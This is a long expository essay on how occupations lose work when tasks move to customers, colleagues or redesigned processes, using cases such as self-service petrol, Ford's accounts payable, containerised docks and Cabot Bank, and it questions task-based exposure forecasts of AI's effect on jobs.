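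Bans on self-service petrol also exist outside the United States, in countries including China, India and Brazil, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

### Typesetters and desktop publishers

In offices the work usually passes to a colleague. Before the 1980s, a designer drew the layout of a printed page and sent it to typesetters and compositors, who set the type and pasted up the page. The designer then marked corrections and sent it back. Desktop publishing software let one person make a change on the screen and see the effect at once. Bessen explains that this made it better for designers to use the software themselves. Employment of typesetters and compositors fell while employment of graphic designers rose.

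The software automated much of the typesetting, but the typesetter's job ended because designers no longer had to send pages out and wait for them to come back. A program that only made typesetters faster would have left pages going back and forth between designer and typesetter. A list of the typesetter's tasks would not have included the waiting, because the designer did it.

The new software also created the occupation of desktop publisher, which has since lost its work in the same way. There were 14,600 desktop publishers in 2016, according to CareerPlanner, a careers site that reproduces the Bureau of Labor Statistics' descriptions, and graphic designers, web designers and editors were increasingly doing their tasks. The Bureau expected the occupation to lose 2,000 jobs by 2026. The Bureau's *Desktop Publishers* now lists only 4,600 jobs in 2025, about 10,000 fewer than in 2016, though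 changes in the Bureau's methods could account for some of the difference. Its forecasters identified the right cause but expected only about a fifth of the loss.

### Typists and secretaries

Typists and secretaries lost work to the people they typed for. On a typewriter, a mistake or a change of mind could mean retyping the whole page, so it made sense to pay someone who typed quickly and accurately. Word processors let slow typists correct errors with almost no effort, and a manager who composes at the keyboard no longer needs to dictate a draft and check it afterwards.

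The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* still attributes the weak outlook for these jobs to other workers taking over the tasks. Staff in many organisations can now prepare their own documents, using tools that the Bureau says include AI systems. Many managers do tasks that their secretaries used to do, and many executive secretaries now support more than one manager.

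Two official sources give very different totals for the number of secretaries and administrative assistants in 2024. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) uses the Current Population Survey, which shows about 3.5 million people in these jobs in 2004, nearly 97 per cent of them women, and 2.1 million in 2024. The Bureau's own projections start from 3,453,100 such jobs in 2024. The survey asks households what work people do, while the projections rely mainly on employers' reports of the posts they fill, so the same person can be classified differently. Comparing the survey's 2004 figure with the projections' 2024 figure would wrongly suggest almost no change in twenty years. The household survey covers both years and shows a fall of 40 per cent.

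The Bureau expects the total to stay almost level until 2034, falling by 12,400 jobs. It expects a gain of 35,300 among medical secretaries, which it attributes to the growth of healthcare, and a loss of 47,700 among all the others.

An exposure score would have flagged secretaries and typesetters, because computers could speed up their tasks. But these workers lost out largely because other people got the tools, which a score calculated from the specialist's own tasks doesn't measure. Bessen's main study, which covers US occupations from 1980 to 2013, suggests that this pattern is general. Employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more, by about 1.7 per cent a year at the average level of use. But an occupation grew more slowly the more other workers in its industry used computers, which cancelled most of the first effect and left a net gain of about 0.45 per cent a year.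 These are associations, and businesses that were already growing may have bought more computers. If the effects are real, a forecaster needs to score the other occupations in the same industry too.

AI makes this harder to judge, because specialists and the people who rely on them can use the same product. The Jamaica Gleaner quotes a worker who now finishes in under five minutes what used to take her hours. A tool that quick may let one secretary support more managers, or it may let the managers do the work themselves, and the time saved on the task would be the same in both cases.

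### Bank tellers

Bank teller jobs survived the arrival of the cash machine, then began to decline when customers stopped coming to the branch. Tellers' routine work is to cash cheques, take deposits and pay out money, and cash machines took over much of this from the 1980s. The customer keys in the request, but the machine checks the account, counts the notes and records the transaction, so most of the change was automation rather than work passed to customers.

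According to econlife (2015), the number of tellers in the United States rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, even as the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000. Bessen's explanation is that each branch needed fewer tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them. Tellers also spent more of their time selling and looking after customers. Bessen mentions deregulation and the savings and loan crisis as other influences on banks' hiring.

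Bessen wrote in 2016 that the number of full-time equivalent tellers had grown by 2 per cent a year since 2000. Fortune (2026) describes total teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. It later fell by about a third, from 502,700 in 2016, according to a copy of older Bureau of Labor Statistics figures at CareerPlanner, to 339,200 in 2025, according to the Bureau's *Tellers*. The Bureau expects 294,500 by 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* finds that job advertisements have fallen further, by almost two-thirds since 2010.

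The Bureau's forecasters also correctly predicted that teller jobs would decline, but they underestimated how fast. In 2016 they projected a loss of 41,700 jobs over ten years, and banks shed about four times that many in nine.

The Bureau attributes the decline in teller jobs to online and mobile banking. Customers who can check balances, pay bills and deposit cheques on a phone have little reason to visit a branch, and banks have closed branches. The total number of tellers is the number of branches multiplied by the number of tellers in each. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers per branch but helped to increase the number of branches, which protected teller jobs overall. Online banking is now reducing the number of branches, and the Bureau expects video kiosks and more capable cash machines to keep reducing the number of tellers in each.

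A forecaster in 1985 who scored bank tellers by their tasks would have been right that machines could do much of the work, but wrong about teller employment for a generation. A forecaster in 2010 who relied on the previous thirty years of stable employment would have been just as misled. Employment then fell because customers changed where they did their banking, which a list of tellers' tasks doesn't cover.

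### Unpaid work and measured productivity

Total employment at petrol stations grew while drivers took over pumping their own fuel, which lends some support to Bessen's view that transfers of work need not cause major job losses overall.

Employment statistics don't count the work of drivers who pump their own petrol, unlike that of the designers who took over page layout. In the early years of self-service, drivers did get something in return. Basker and colleagues estimate that self-service petrol cost about 7 per cent less than full-service in 1982. The writer Craig Lambert's complaint, quoted in Washington Monthly, that service stations have cut their payrolls by getting customers to do the jobs "without pay" is therefore too strong for that period. Basker and colleagues also calculate that, on a typical pump at a station with both kinds, full service brought in between $5,740 and $10,740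 a year in higher prices and cost only about $1,680 more in wages. They take the gap as a sign that stations were overcharging the drivers who were least willing to do without service. Once full service had almost disappeared, there was no longer a higher price to compare with the self-service price.

The attendants' jobs disappeared whether or not drivers received a fair discount. It is also unclear whether the total amount of labour, paid and unpaid, stayed the same. Basker and colleagues infer the customers' share from the shortfall in attendants, so their estimate assumes that the work per gallon did not change and can't test it. Self-service probably saved some labour. By their figures, full-service stations employed about 1.6 attendants for every one they would have needed if cars had arrived continuously, partly because attendants spent time waiting for cars. Drivers had to be at the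 station anyway while the tank filled. Bessen's suggestion that self-service might take more labour fits an occasional user of an airport kiosk better than someone who buys petrol every week.

Transferring tasks to customers also distorts the statistics that economists use to look for automation. Productivity at a petrol station is usually measured as sales or gallons per employee. When drivers do part of the work, stations need fewer employees for the same sales, so measured productivity rises even if nobody has become more efficient. Basker and colleagues corrected for this by counting each self-service gallon as 0.77 of a gallon, in line with the 23 per cent saving in attendants. They found that, at stations with no shop or repair business, the usual measure was 7.5 per cent too high in 1977 and 20 per cent too high in 1992. They estimated that this overstated productivity growth over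 the fifteen years by 12.5 per cent.

In economic data, a petrol station that switched to self-service looks much like one that installed better machines, because both sell more petrol with fewer paid workers. Economists could correct for this only because the census recorded gallons separately for each kind of service. Most retail industries have no comparable figure, and nobody records how long shoppers spend scanning their own groceries.

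Work also moves from households to paid workers. Basker and colleagues mention prepared meals and grocery delivery, and the much older move of weaving from the home to the factory. A forecast that starts from the tasks of existing occupations will miss both these gains and the attendants' losses, because the work that customers do for themselves is not in anyone's job description.

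## Steps removed when a process is redesigned

Many tasks in offices and transport exist only because of how a firm arranges its work. A clerk compares invoices with orders, for instance, because the firm pays when an invoice arrives. If the firm changes this arrangement, the task ends, and no machine or other person has to take it over. Self-service petrol is different, because drivers take over a task that somebody has to do.

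*Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes an insurance company whose regional offices regularly sent reports to head office, where staff filed them and never used them. At another insurer, clerks had to enter the same data as many as five times because departments used computer systems that did not share information. An AI system could probably write the reports and copy the data faster, so an exposure score would count both tasks as exposed. But the first insurer could have stopped the reports without any new technology, once it found that nobody used them.

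Hammer thinks such tasks are common because firms designed most of their processes in the 1950s, before modern computers. Only one department at a time could work on a paper file, so firms split the work into steps and passed the file along. Each hand-off created additional tasks.

### Ford's accounts payable department

In the early 1980s, during a slump in the American car industry, Ford's managers looked for savings in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. It employed more than 500 people in North America, and they expected better procedures and new computers to cut that number by about 20 per cent. Then they looked at the Japanese carmaker Mazda, which had five people in accounts payable. Even after adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, they concluded that Ford's department was five times as large as it should be.

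Ford's clerks paid a supplier only after matching three documents: a copy of the order from the purchasing department, a receiving document from the staff who took in the goods, and the supplier's invoice. Fourteen items of data had to agree. When they didn't, the clerks had to hold up the payment, look for the cause and write more documents, and these cases took up most of their time.

Ford asked suppliers to stop sending invoices, rather than helping its clerks investigate these mismatches faster. The purchasing department entered each order into a shared database, and when the goods arrived, a clerk at the loading dock looked up the order on a computer terminal. If there was an order, the clerk accepted the goods and recorded the delivery; otherwise, the goods went back.

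| Task in the old process | Who or what did it afterwards |
|---|---|
| Compare the documents | The computer, which compared 3 items instead of 14 |
| Investigate mismatches | Nobody, since Hammer reports that there were no more mismatches |
| Check the delivery against an order | The clerk at the loading dock |
| Write the cheque | The computer |
| Send the cheque | Accounts payable, as before |
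| Send an invoice | Nobody |

Computers automated some of the clerks' work in Ford's new process. But the clerks' most time-consuming task ended because Ford removed its cause by paying when it received the goods instead of when it received the invoice. Hammer reports that Ford needed 75 per cent fewer staff where it installed the new process. A cut of that size across the whole department would have left about 125 people, close to the 100 that the comparison with Mazda implied.

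A score based on the clerks' own tasks would have missed this possibility, as with the invented invoice clerk, because other departments caused most of their work. Hammer writes that Ford found it futile to redesign accounts payable alone and also had to change purchasing and receiving.

The new process also created some work elsewhere. Dock clerks had to learn to use terminals and decide whether to accept deliveries, and purchasing staff had to make sure each order showed where to send the cheque. At least one supplier, whose accounting system depended on invoices, kept printing them and then threw them away. Because of this extra work, Ford's overall saving in labour was probably smaller than the cut in accounts payable suggests, but Hammer gives no figures for it.

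### Mutual Benefit Life

At Mutual Benefit Life, then the eighteenth largest life insurer in the United States, an application for a policy could go through 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. The steps included checking the applicant's credit, quoting a price and assessing the risk. The process took at least 24 hours and typically 5 to 25 days, most of which the application spent in transit between departments. Another insurer estimated that it took 22 days to process an application but only 17 minutes to do the actual work. If those were eight-hour working days, the work took less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

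The company's president demanded a 60 per cent improvement in productivity. The managers assigned to the job made one employee, called a case manager, responsible for each application from its arrival until the company issued the policy. The case manager used an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and could ask a senior underwriter or a doctor for help with hard cases. The average processing time fell to between two and five days, and the fastest applications took four hours.

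Replacing 19 people with one case manager on each application does not mean that 18 out of 19 jobs disappeared, because each of the 19 had worked on many applications and the case manager spent longer on each one than any of them had. Hammer says that case managers could handle more than twice the company's previous volume of new applications, but he does not say how many case managers there were. The only job losses he counts are 100 positions in field offices, though he also says the company needed fewer layers of managers.

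Most of the original tasks, such as checking credit and assessing risk, continued after the change. Files no longer passed between departments, so the company had no reason to employ a separate person for each step. Its personnel staff had to devise new job grades, because the old scheme had no place for an employee with so much responsibility and no subordinates.

A firm can also combine this kind of redesign with shifting work to customers. *Multiple personalities* (Pruijt, 1998) describes how the telephone company Bell Atlantic redesigned the way it connected customers to their chosen long-distance carriers. It first gave the work to teams that handled the whole process. It then planned to replace each team with one worker, and finally to let customers do the work themselves. The plan was to cut labour costs by 93 per cent, far more than speeding up the original jobs could have saved.

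### How far to trust the reengineering cases

Hammer had a commercial interest in these stories. He ran a consulting firm and based the article partly on work with Index Group, a consultancy where James Champy and Thomas Davenport were developing similar ideas. In 1987 he coined the name *reengineering* for the approach, in which managers redesign a whole process from scratch instead of computerising the existing one. *Revisiting Reengineering*, by the columnist Art Kleiner in strategy+business, recounts how Index's researchers collected anecdotes about redesigned work, including Ford's. The researchers were looking for successes, so the cases show that redesign can remove a large share of a department's work, but not how often it does.

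The Ford case is also weaker evidence for reengineering than Hammer made it seem. Pruijt points out that Ford carried out the project as *total quality management*, an approach that gives employees some control over improvements to their work. Hammer and Champy relabelled it as reengineering in their 1993 bestseller. In Kleiner's retelling, Ford eliminated three-quarters of its accounts payable staff, but Hammer claimed the 75 per cent cut only for places where Ford had installed the new process, and he did not say how many there were. The mechanism is still hard to dispute, because clerks have no invoices to match when suppliers stop sending them.

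Reengineering spread quickly. By 1994, 69 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had a project under way, according to *The Reengineering Is Coming*, from the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes a rival school of management. Hammer and Champy themselves estimated that between 50 and 70 per cent of projects failed. Kleiner reports that, according to studies from the early 1990s, at least 70 per cent made things worse. The Lean Enterprise Institute gives the same figure for projects that "failed or made things worse". These figures are not directly comparable, since a company can miss an ambitious target without doing any harm, but by any of them a forecaster in 1994 should have expected most projects to disappoint.

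Some projects failed because the redesign removed work that customers valued. Pruijt quotes an account of how the parcel company UPS reorganised its deliveries to make them faster and supervised its drivers more closely. Customers turned out to care more about talking to the driver than about getting a parcel by 10.30 in the morning. UPS then hired more drivers and gave them more time for each delivery. On a list of a driver's tasks, these conversations might have looked like wasted time.

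Critics also blamed reengineering for mass layoffs. The Lean Enterprise Institute reports that large US firms announced roughly 600,000 layoffs in 1993, 25 per cent more than the year before, and that 18 of the 25 biggest job cuts were at companies pursuing reengineering. The second figure is very weak evidence that reengineering caused the cuts, because if 69 per cent of large companies were reengineering, about 17 of any 25 chosen at random would have been doing so.

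Davenport's recollections are more informative about how firms used the word "reengineering". He told Kleiner that Pacific Bell, another telephone company, had announced 10,000 layoffs through reengineering before it had finished the redesign, when it was "nowhere near the point" of knowing how many people the new processes would need. From 1995, Hammer, Champy and Davenport all apologised publicly. Hammer admitted to the *Wall Street Journal* that he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension".

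Davenport's *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI* (2026) repeats that several companies in the 1990s claimed to be reengineering when they were only laying people off. Davenport is not surprised to see companies doing the same with AI now. He still recommends redesign, and he advises the consulting firm Deloitte, so he is not neutral. But he also warns that most companies don't have a clear picture of their own processes, and that implementing a new design can take many months and cost millions of dollars. An employer's statement that reengineering or AI has made jobs unnecessary is therefore poor evidence that the tasks ended along with the jobs.

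### Containers and dock workers

For container shipping, court records describe how the work changed and employment statistics show how many jobs disappeared, so the evidence does not depend on consultants.

Before containers, longshoremen (the American term for dock workers) moved cargo piece by piece. According to a 1980 U.S. Supreme Court ruling, they took the goods from the back of a truck, checked and sorted them, stacked them on pallets, moved the pallets to the ship by forklift and lifted them into the hold with a sling or hook. For incoming ships they did the same in reverse. Labour made up about half the total cost of shipping goods by sea in that period, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

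A container is a reusable metal box, then between 20 and 40 feet long, that travels from truck to ship and back to a truck without being opened. A crane lifts it aboard, which is automation. Employees of the manufacturer, or of a *consolidator* that combines small shipments, pack it at a factory or warehouse, so packing moved inland to other firms. Most of the handling in between no longer happens. One estimate the Court cited was that loading or unloading a ship took 36 to 48 hours with containers, compared with seven or eight days without.

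Greenwald writes in *The Political Economy of Containerization* that in 1950 a ship in the port of New York and New Jersey could keep hundreds of men busy for weeks, and that by 1975 dozens of workers could handle one in hours. Container shipping began there in the late 1950s, but in 1966 containers still carried only 3 per cent of the port's general cargo.

A forecaster who scored longshoremen's tasks in 1955 would probably have rated them as safe from automation, because stowing sacks, barrels and crates of different shapes took strength and judgement that no machine had. Containers removed the need for such a machine. Shippers packed the mixed goods into standard boxes before the goods reached the port, and the crane only had to lift the boxes.

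New York City had more than 50,000 longshoremen in the 1950s, according to the Taipei Times. Talley, in *Port Dockworkers*, reports that dockworker jobs across the United States fell from 80,000 in 1967 to 11,400 in 1986, a loss of 86 per cent. Talley attributes the worldwide decline in these jobs to privatisation, changes in how ports are run, and labour-saving technology such as the container. The 1986 figure may use a narrow definition, since the longshoremen's union on the East and Gulf coasts had about 45,000 members in 2024, including clerks, checkers and repair workers.

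That union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), resisted the container but settled for a share of the work and the savings. In 1959 it agreed to let employers in New York use containers freely in return for royalties on those that other workers packed away from the pier. In 1967 the ILA demanded that its members pack and unpack every container that crossed the piers. After a long strike, it won more limited "Rules on Containers" in 1969. If a container held goods for several owners and was due to be packed or unpacked within 50 miles of the port, longshoremen had to do the work at the pier, unless the owner's own employees did it. The shipping company had to pay damages, later set at $1,000, for each container handled in violation of the rules.

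About 80 per cent of containers still crossed the piers unopened. Longshoremen packed and unpacked the other 20 per cent, even when a consolidator's employees had already done the same work inland. In those cases the union had preserved a task that the new process no longer needed.

Truckers and consolidators challenged the rules before the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law. The Board ruled against the union because longshoremen had never packed containers away from the pier, so they could not be preserving their traditional work. In 1980 the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that the Board had defined the work wrongly and should have started from what longshoremen did before containers. The dissenting judges thought that filling a container away from the pier was the same as loading a truck, which had always been other people's work.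 In 1985 the Court held that the rules were lawful under labour law. The Justice Department (1988) noted this ruling in a later case, in which the Federal Maritime Commission had found that shipping companies broke other laws by putting the rules into their tariffs.

Forecasters face the same problem as the judges, as they do with the telegraph operator. They have to decide whether packing a container counts as loading a ship, in which case other firms took over the longshoremen's work, or as loading a truck, in which case that work ended.

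The ILA also won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours because of containers. According to Marc Levinson, who wrote a history of container shipping, a tax on containers still funded this income in New York in 2005. Time's *More pay for little or no work?* describes longshoremen who checked in at the hiring hall at 7.30 in the morning and could go home by nine if there was no work. The labour historian Freeman (2021), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, concludes that New York's unions had some success in protecting their own members' jobs but less in preserving such jobs for later generations.

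The same pattern occurred in Britain. Container ships arrived there in 1966, and the number of dock workers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1961 and 2001, according to *Off the Waterfront* (El-Sahli and Upward, 2015). A 1972 agreement protected dockers from compulsory redundancy, and if their employer went out of business, they could expect dock work with another. Employers had to rely on voluntary severance until 1989, when the government abolished the National Dock Labour Scheme. More than 7,200 dockers lost their jobs in the next three years.

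El-Sahli and Upward used census records to follow dockers in England and Wales from 1971 to 2011 and compared them with similar men in other unskilled jobs. In 1981, while the guarantee still applied, the dockers were more likely to be in work. Even after 1989, they did no worse than the other men. El-Sahli and Upward acknowledge in *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (LSE Business Review, 2017) that this is a modest result, because unskilled men in general did very badly in these decades.

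The areas around the ports were affected for longer than the dockers. Districts with a major port had a higher employment rate than other districts in 1971, but a lower one 20 years later and still in 2011. As the docks closed, East London lost about 150,000 jobs between 1966 and 1976, roughly a fifth of its total. Warehouses and factories no longer had to be near a port, because containers made it cheap to move goods by road and rail. *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006) identifies the same effect as a major cause of the collapse of New York's industry between 1967 and 1975. Factory workers could therefore lose their jobs because of containers even if their own tasks had not changed.

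### The same technology on two floors of a bank

In the Ford and container cases, the technology and the reorganisation arrived together, so it is hard to tell how many jobs each removed. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied a large US bank, which they called Cabot Bank, where part of the reorganisation came before the technology. Starting in 1998, they interviewed its workers and managers over 15 months, watched the work for about ten hours in each of two departments, and collected the bank's figures on staff and pay.

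Cabot processed 2.8 million cheques a day. The department on the ground floor handled ordinary deposits, and the one upstairs handled *exceptions*, the 3 per cent or so that needed individual attention, such as overdrafts and cheques that customers wanted to stop. In 1994 the bank began installing cameras that made a digital image of every cheque, along with software that read the amounts. Several clerks could now look at the same cheque at once, and nobody had to carry it from one desk to another.

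Before the change, each operator downstairs removed staples and paper clips, typed in the amount of each cheque, checked the total against the deposit slip and looked for errors. The software took over reading the amounts on clear cheques, and by 1999 it could read 57 per cent of them. The bank divided the rest of the work among three specialised jobs. Preparers removed the staples, keyers typed in the amounts that the software could not read, and balancers tracked down errors.

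The downstairs department employed 67 workers per million cheques in 1988 and 53 in 1998. Over the same period, the bank took over other banks and the number of cheques nearly tripled, so the department's staff grew from 67 to 148. Autor and colleagues suspect that the old job had combined so many tasks because moving paper between workers was expensive. Once workers could share the images cheaply instead, the bank could gain from specialisation.

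Upstairs, the bank instead combined narrow jobs into a broad one. Separate groups of clerks had handled overdrafts, stopped cheques and signatures on large cheques, and another 30 or so people moved boxes of paper between them. If a customer who was short of money wrote a large cheque and then stopped it, three clerks each had to find the same piece of paper, and the bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees. When managers asked the clerks how to improve the work, they broadly agreed that one person should handle all the exceptions on an account.

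The bank designed the new arrangement with imaging in mind but introduced it before the imaging system was running upstairs. It had employed 650 people to handle 65,000 exceptions a day. It employed 530 by the end of 1995 and, after imaging arrived, 470 by the end of 1996, so 120 of the 180 lost jobs went before the clerks had the new technology. The clerks still checked signatures, stopped cheques and dealt with overdrafts, so the list of tasks that a forecaster would score had barely changed when almost a fifth of the jobs had gone.

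Autor and colleagues credit about two-thirds of the productivity gain to reorganisation and the other third to technology. The split probably depends on which change came first. Reorganisation cut the number of clerks who had to search for a cheque from three to one, and imaging made each search much quicker. If imaging had come first, reorganisation would have saved less search time, and they would have credited more of the gain to technology. The figures also come from managers at a single bank, Cabot.

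Even so, the bank could have reorganised the department years earlier without imaging. Managers said they had been too busy absorbing newly acquired banks to consider it. Autor and colleagues think the prospect of larger savings with imaging may have persuaded managers to reorganise. If so, imaging caused most of the job losses before anyone in the department had used it.

Average pay in the reorganised jobs upstairs also rose, from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour after inflation, and the bank began to recruit college graduates. It did not have to lay anyone off, because about 30 per cent of the department's workers had been leaving each year. But high-school graduates had held almost all of the 180 lost posts, so there were fewer openings for people with that level of education.

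*Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the Boston Fed's shorter account of the study, attributes the difference between the floors mainly to how closely the tasks were related. A clerk upstairs who knew about a stopped cheque could deal better with an overdraft on the same account, whereas removing staples downstairs did not help anyone find an error in a deposit. The managers' aims also mattered, because the vice-president in charge of exceptions wanted more interesting jobs as well as fewer workers.

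The technology did not require either design. A Cabot manager said some other banks had installed cheque imaging and still kept separate clerks for each kind of exception. Autor and colleagues expected competition to favour Cabot's broader jobs in the long run, but it was too early to tell when they wrote.

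## Layers of management and contracting removed

Firms need supervisors to oversee people and arrange hand-offs between them, so the number of supervisors depends on a firm's structure at least as much as on the tasks supervisors do. When Mutual Benefit Life gave each insurance application to a single case manager, it needed fewer layers of managers, even though nobody had found a faster way to manage.

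A manager's *span of control* is the number of people who report directly to them. If every manager has a span of eight, a firm with 4,096 workers needs 512 supervisors for the workers, 64 managers for the supervisors, eight more above them and a chief executive, or 585 managers in four levels. With a span of 16, it needs 256, 16 and one, or 273 managers in three levels. Doubling the span removes more than half of the managers and one level. The remaining managers still assign work, check it and answer questions, so their task list, and any exposure score calculated from it, would be the same at either span.

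Removing a level of management is called *delayering*, and large American firms did a good deal of it in the late twentieth century. Earlier firms removed a different kind of boss, who ran a crew inside the factory but was not a company manager.

### Inside contractors at Winchester

In many nineteenth-century American factories, the company owned the plant and agreed a price for each finished component with an *inside contractor*. The contractor hired a crew, set its wages, decided how to do the work, and kept what was left after paying the costs. A contractor was already making swords this way inside the government armoury at Springfield in 1798.

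*The Inside Contract System* (Buttrick, 1952) examines inside contracting at the Winchester Repeating Arms Company, a gunmaker in New Haven, Connecticut. By 1880 Winchester had a separate contractor for each stage of making a gun barrel: forging, drilling, machining, filing, fitting the sights and colouring the metal. In 1881 contractors employed 48 per cent of the people in the gun shop, and 57 per cent of the shop's payroll went to contractors and their crews. The payroll share is probably higher partly because it includes the contractors' own incomes.

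A contractor drew a daily wage from Winchester as well as the profit on the components. If he made a loss, the company either split it with him or carried it on his account until later profits covered it, depending on the cause and on how much power he had. Some contractors did very well. One, named Tilton, averaged $10,380 a year between 1881 and 1893, more than any company official except the president. Others moved in and out of the role, and a machinist could be a contractor one month and a contractor's helper the next. A census-taker would presumably have recorded the same occupation for him both times.

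Contracting spared owners from managing a workforce, but it also left them knowing little about it. An observer tried to find out what several English plants paid in 1886 but could not, because contractors did the hiring. The gunmaker Colt began to set minimum wages that its contractors had to pay.

Winchester went further and got rid of the contractors. *Winchester's use of "Contractors"* (Maverick, 2013), a post on a gun collectors' forum, quotes Harold Williamson's company history, which attributes the change to the need to absorb a rapidly growing workforce and to increasing dissatisfaction with the contractors. Winchester began to reduce their number in about 1904 and had almost none left by 1914. Other manufacturers, including Colt, Remington and Singer, still used the system in 1910.

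Winchester replaced the contractors with its own foremen, expecting to save money. The superintendent later admitted his surprise that costs had risen "in practically every instance", though usually only slightly. He still preferred the new arrangement because "the Company had better control of the job". Buttrick argues that the higher costs had no bearing on the decision, because managers expected costs to fall when they made it.

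Foremen, not machines, took over the contractors' work of directing the crews. The contractors' independence disappeared, along with the profit that came with it. A contractor who stayed on as a foreman would have done much the same work each day for a salary. He would also have lost some of his standing in the town. Buttrick traces that standing partly to the contractors' power to find jobs for friends, relatives and neighbours. Total employment at Winchester grew from 4,559 to 11,516 between 1909 and 1915, so a count of the company's jobs would not have revealed the loss of the contractors' positions.

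Winchester eliminated its contractors and kept the system that replaced them even though it turned out to cost more. The usual economic explanation of job loss, that an employer eliminates a post when it finds a cheaper way to get the work done, does not fit this case.

### Foremen and personnel departments

The power to hire and fire then moved again. *Sumner Slichter on Personnel Management and Employee Representation Before the New Deal* (2003) reports that foremen and gang bosses still ran employment in American industry at the start of the First World War, informally and often capriciously. Some were grand figures, such as the foremen of a silversmith's firm who came to work in silk hats and cutaway coats, according to *A Very Different Age*, a history of the period.

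Over the next fifteen years, personnel departments in large companies took over much of the hiring, dismissal and setting of pay, and replaced the foreman's judgement with written rules. The Slichter article says that personnel management was unknown in American industry when the war began, but that can be true only of specialised departments. *A Very Different Age* describes how Stuyvesant Fish, president of the Illinois Central Railroad until 1906, complained of "an absence of system" and introduced a code of personnel policies.

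Foremen lost some of their most important tasks in this change but kept their posts, because they still had crews to direct even without the power to hire. The lost tasks went to specialists, whereas the typists described earlier lost their work to colleagues who were not specialists. The number of foremen does not reflect this loss of tasks, and a forecast based on what foremen did in 1914 would not have matched the job they held by 1929.

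### Flatter hierarchies in large firms

*The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) is the best-known measurement of delayering. It uses surveys by the consulting firm Hewitt Associates, which recorded managers' job descriptions, reporting lines and pay in more than 300 large US firms from 1986 to 1999.

The number of positions reporting directly to the chief executive rose significantly over time, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell. More division heads reported directly to the chief executive, and firms made more of them company officers.

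This is good evidence that reporting lines changed, since it rests on records of who answered to whom rather than on company announcements. It is much weaker evidence about jobs. A firm that removes the executive between its division heads and its chief executive cuts a few highly paid posts. The number of people reporting to the chief executive also grows when the firm adds a senior position, such as a head of technology, so an increase can mean more executives. The database covers only the upper part of the hierarchy, so a firm could lose a level there and keep every supervisor in its factories and offices.

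Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, argues that the data do not support a general trend towards smaller and flatter firms. Klein relies on a later summary of the evidence by Julie Wulf, who had helped to document the flattening. Her earlier findings and Klein's claim are compatible if firms became flatter near the top but not all the way down. Klein also objects to the popular theory that computers and global markets have made the corporate hierarchy obsolete. Such changes make it cheaper both to deal with outside firms and to run things inside, so their net effect on a firm's size and shape could go either way.

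### The firm as a hierarchy for solving problems

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model that explains why technology can either reduce or increase the number of managers. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues simplified and tested this model in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2013; journal version 2014).

Workers in the model run into problems as they produce things, some common and some rare. Each worker learns to solve the common ones and passes the rest to a manager, who can solve them all. Economists call this *management by exception*. It makes sense because learning takes effort, and it isn't worth teaching everyone to solve rare problems.

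Number the kinds of problem from 0, the commonest, to 1, the rarest. If workers learn the kinds from 0 up to z, they can solve a share F(z) of the problems that come up, and they ask for help with the remaining 1 − F(z). Let h be the share of a manager's time needed to answer one worker who asked about everything. A firm with N workers then needs:

managers = N × h × (1 − F(z))

The span of control is N divided by this number, or 1 ÷ [h(1 − F(z))]. The firm chooses z so that teaching workers one more kind of problem costs as much as having them ask about it:

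a = h × f(z) × (a + w)

Here a is the cost of learning to solve every kind of problem, w is the manager's wage, and f(z) is how often a problem of kind z comes up. The manager costs a + w because the manager has to learn everything and also draws a wage.

When information is easier to get, workers learn to solve rarer kinds of problem and ask fewer questions, so each manager can supervise more of them. When communication is easier, workers ask their manager more and learn less, so managers make more of the decisions.

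An invented example illustrates the rough sizes. Suppose f(z) = 2(1 − z), so problems become steadily rarer as z rises. Costs are measured as a share of one worker's output, with a = 0.2 and w = 0.4. Initially, h = 0.5.

| | Problems that workers solve themselves | Workers per manager | Managers for 900 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 89% | 18 | 50 |
| Learning costs half as much | 96% | 50 | 18 |
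| Asking costs half as much | 56% | 9 | 100 |

The firm in the last row doubles its managers but saves more on training workers than it spends on the extra managers. It needs more managers because workers ask four times as many questions as before; 25 managers could have answered the original number. With a different pattern of problems the number of managers could fall, so Bloom and colleagues predict that cheaper communication will reduce workers' autonomy but make no prediction about the span of control.

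Faster communication can move decisions up an organisation, while easier access to information can move them down. A century ago, an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Once asking became quick, ambassadors attended many events but made few major decisions. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor, because the information has become easier to get.

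In this model a firm can lose most of its managers without any technology doing a manager's job. The number of managers depends on what workers know and how often they ask for help, and a list of the manager's tasks includes neither. AI could raise or lower that number. An assistant that answers workers' questions makes it easier for them to know things, while one that sorts and summarises their messages for a manager makes it easier for them to ask.

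### Testing the model in factories

Bloom and colleagues tested the predictions on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. They asked how much the manager could invest without permission from head office, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided up their own tasks, and how many people reported directly to the plant manager. The team matched the answers to a commercial database of the technology each firm had used between 2000 and 2006.

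It treated enterprise resource planning (ERP) and computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) software as information technology, and intranets, or internal data networks, as communication technology. ERP brings a company's data on sales, stocks and finance into one system, while CAD/CAM helps workers on the factory floor.

The results mostly fit the model. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP and less in firms with intranets. Workers had more autonomy in plants with CAD/CAM, and the managers of those plants had more direct reports. Intranets were associated with slightly less autonomy for workers and fewer direct reports for plant managers, but neither link was statistically significant.

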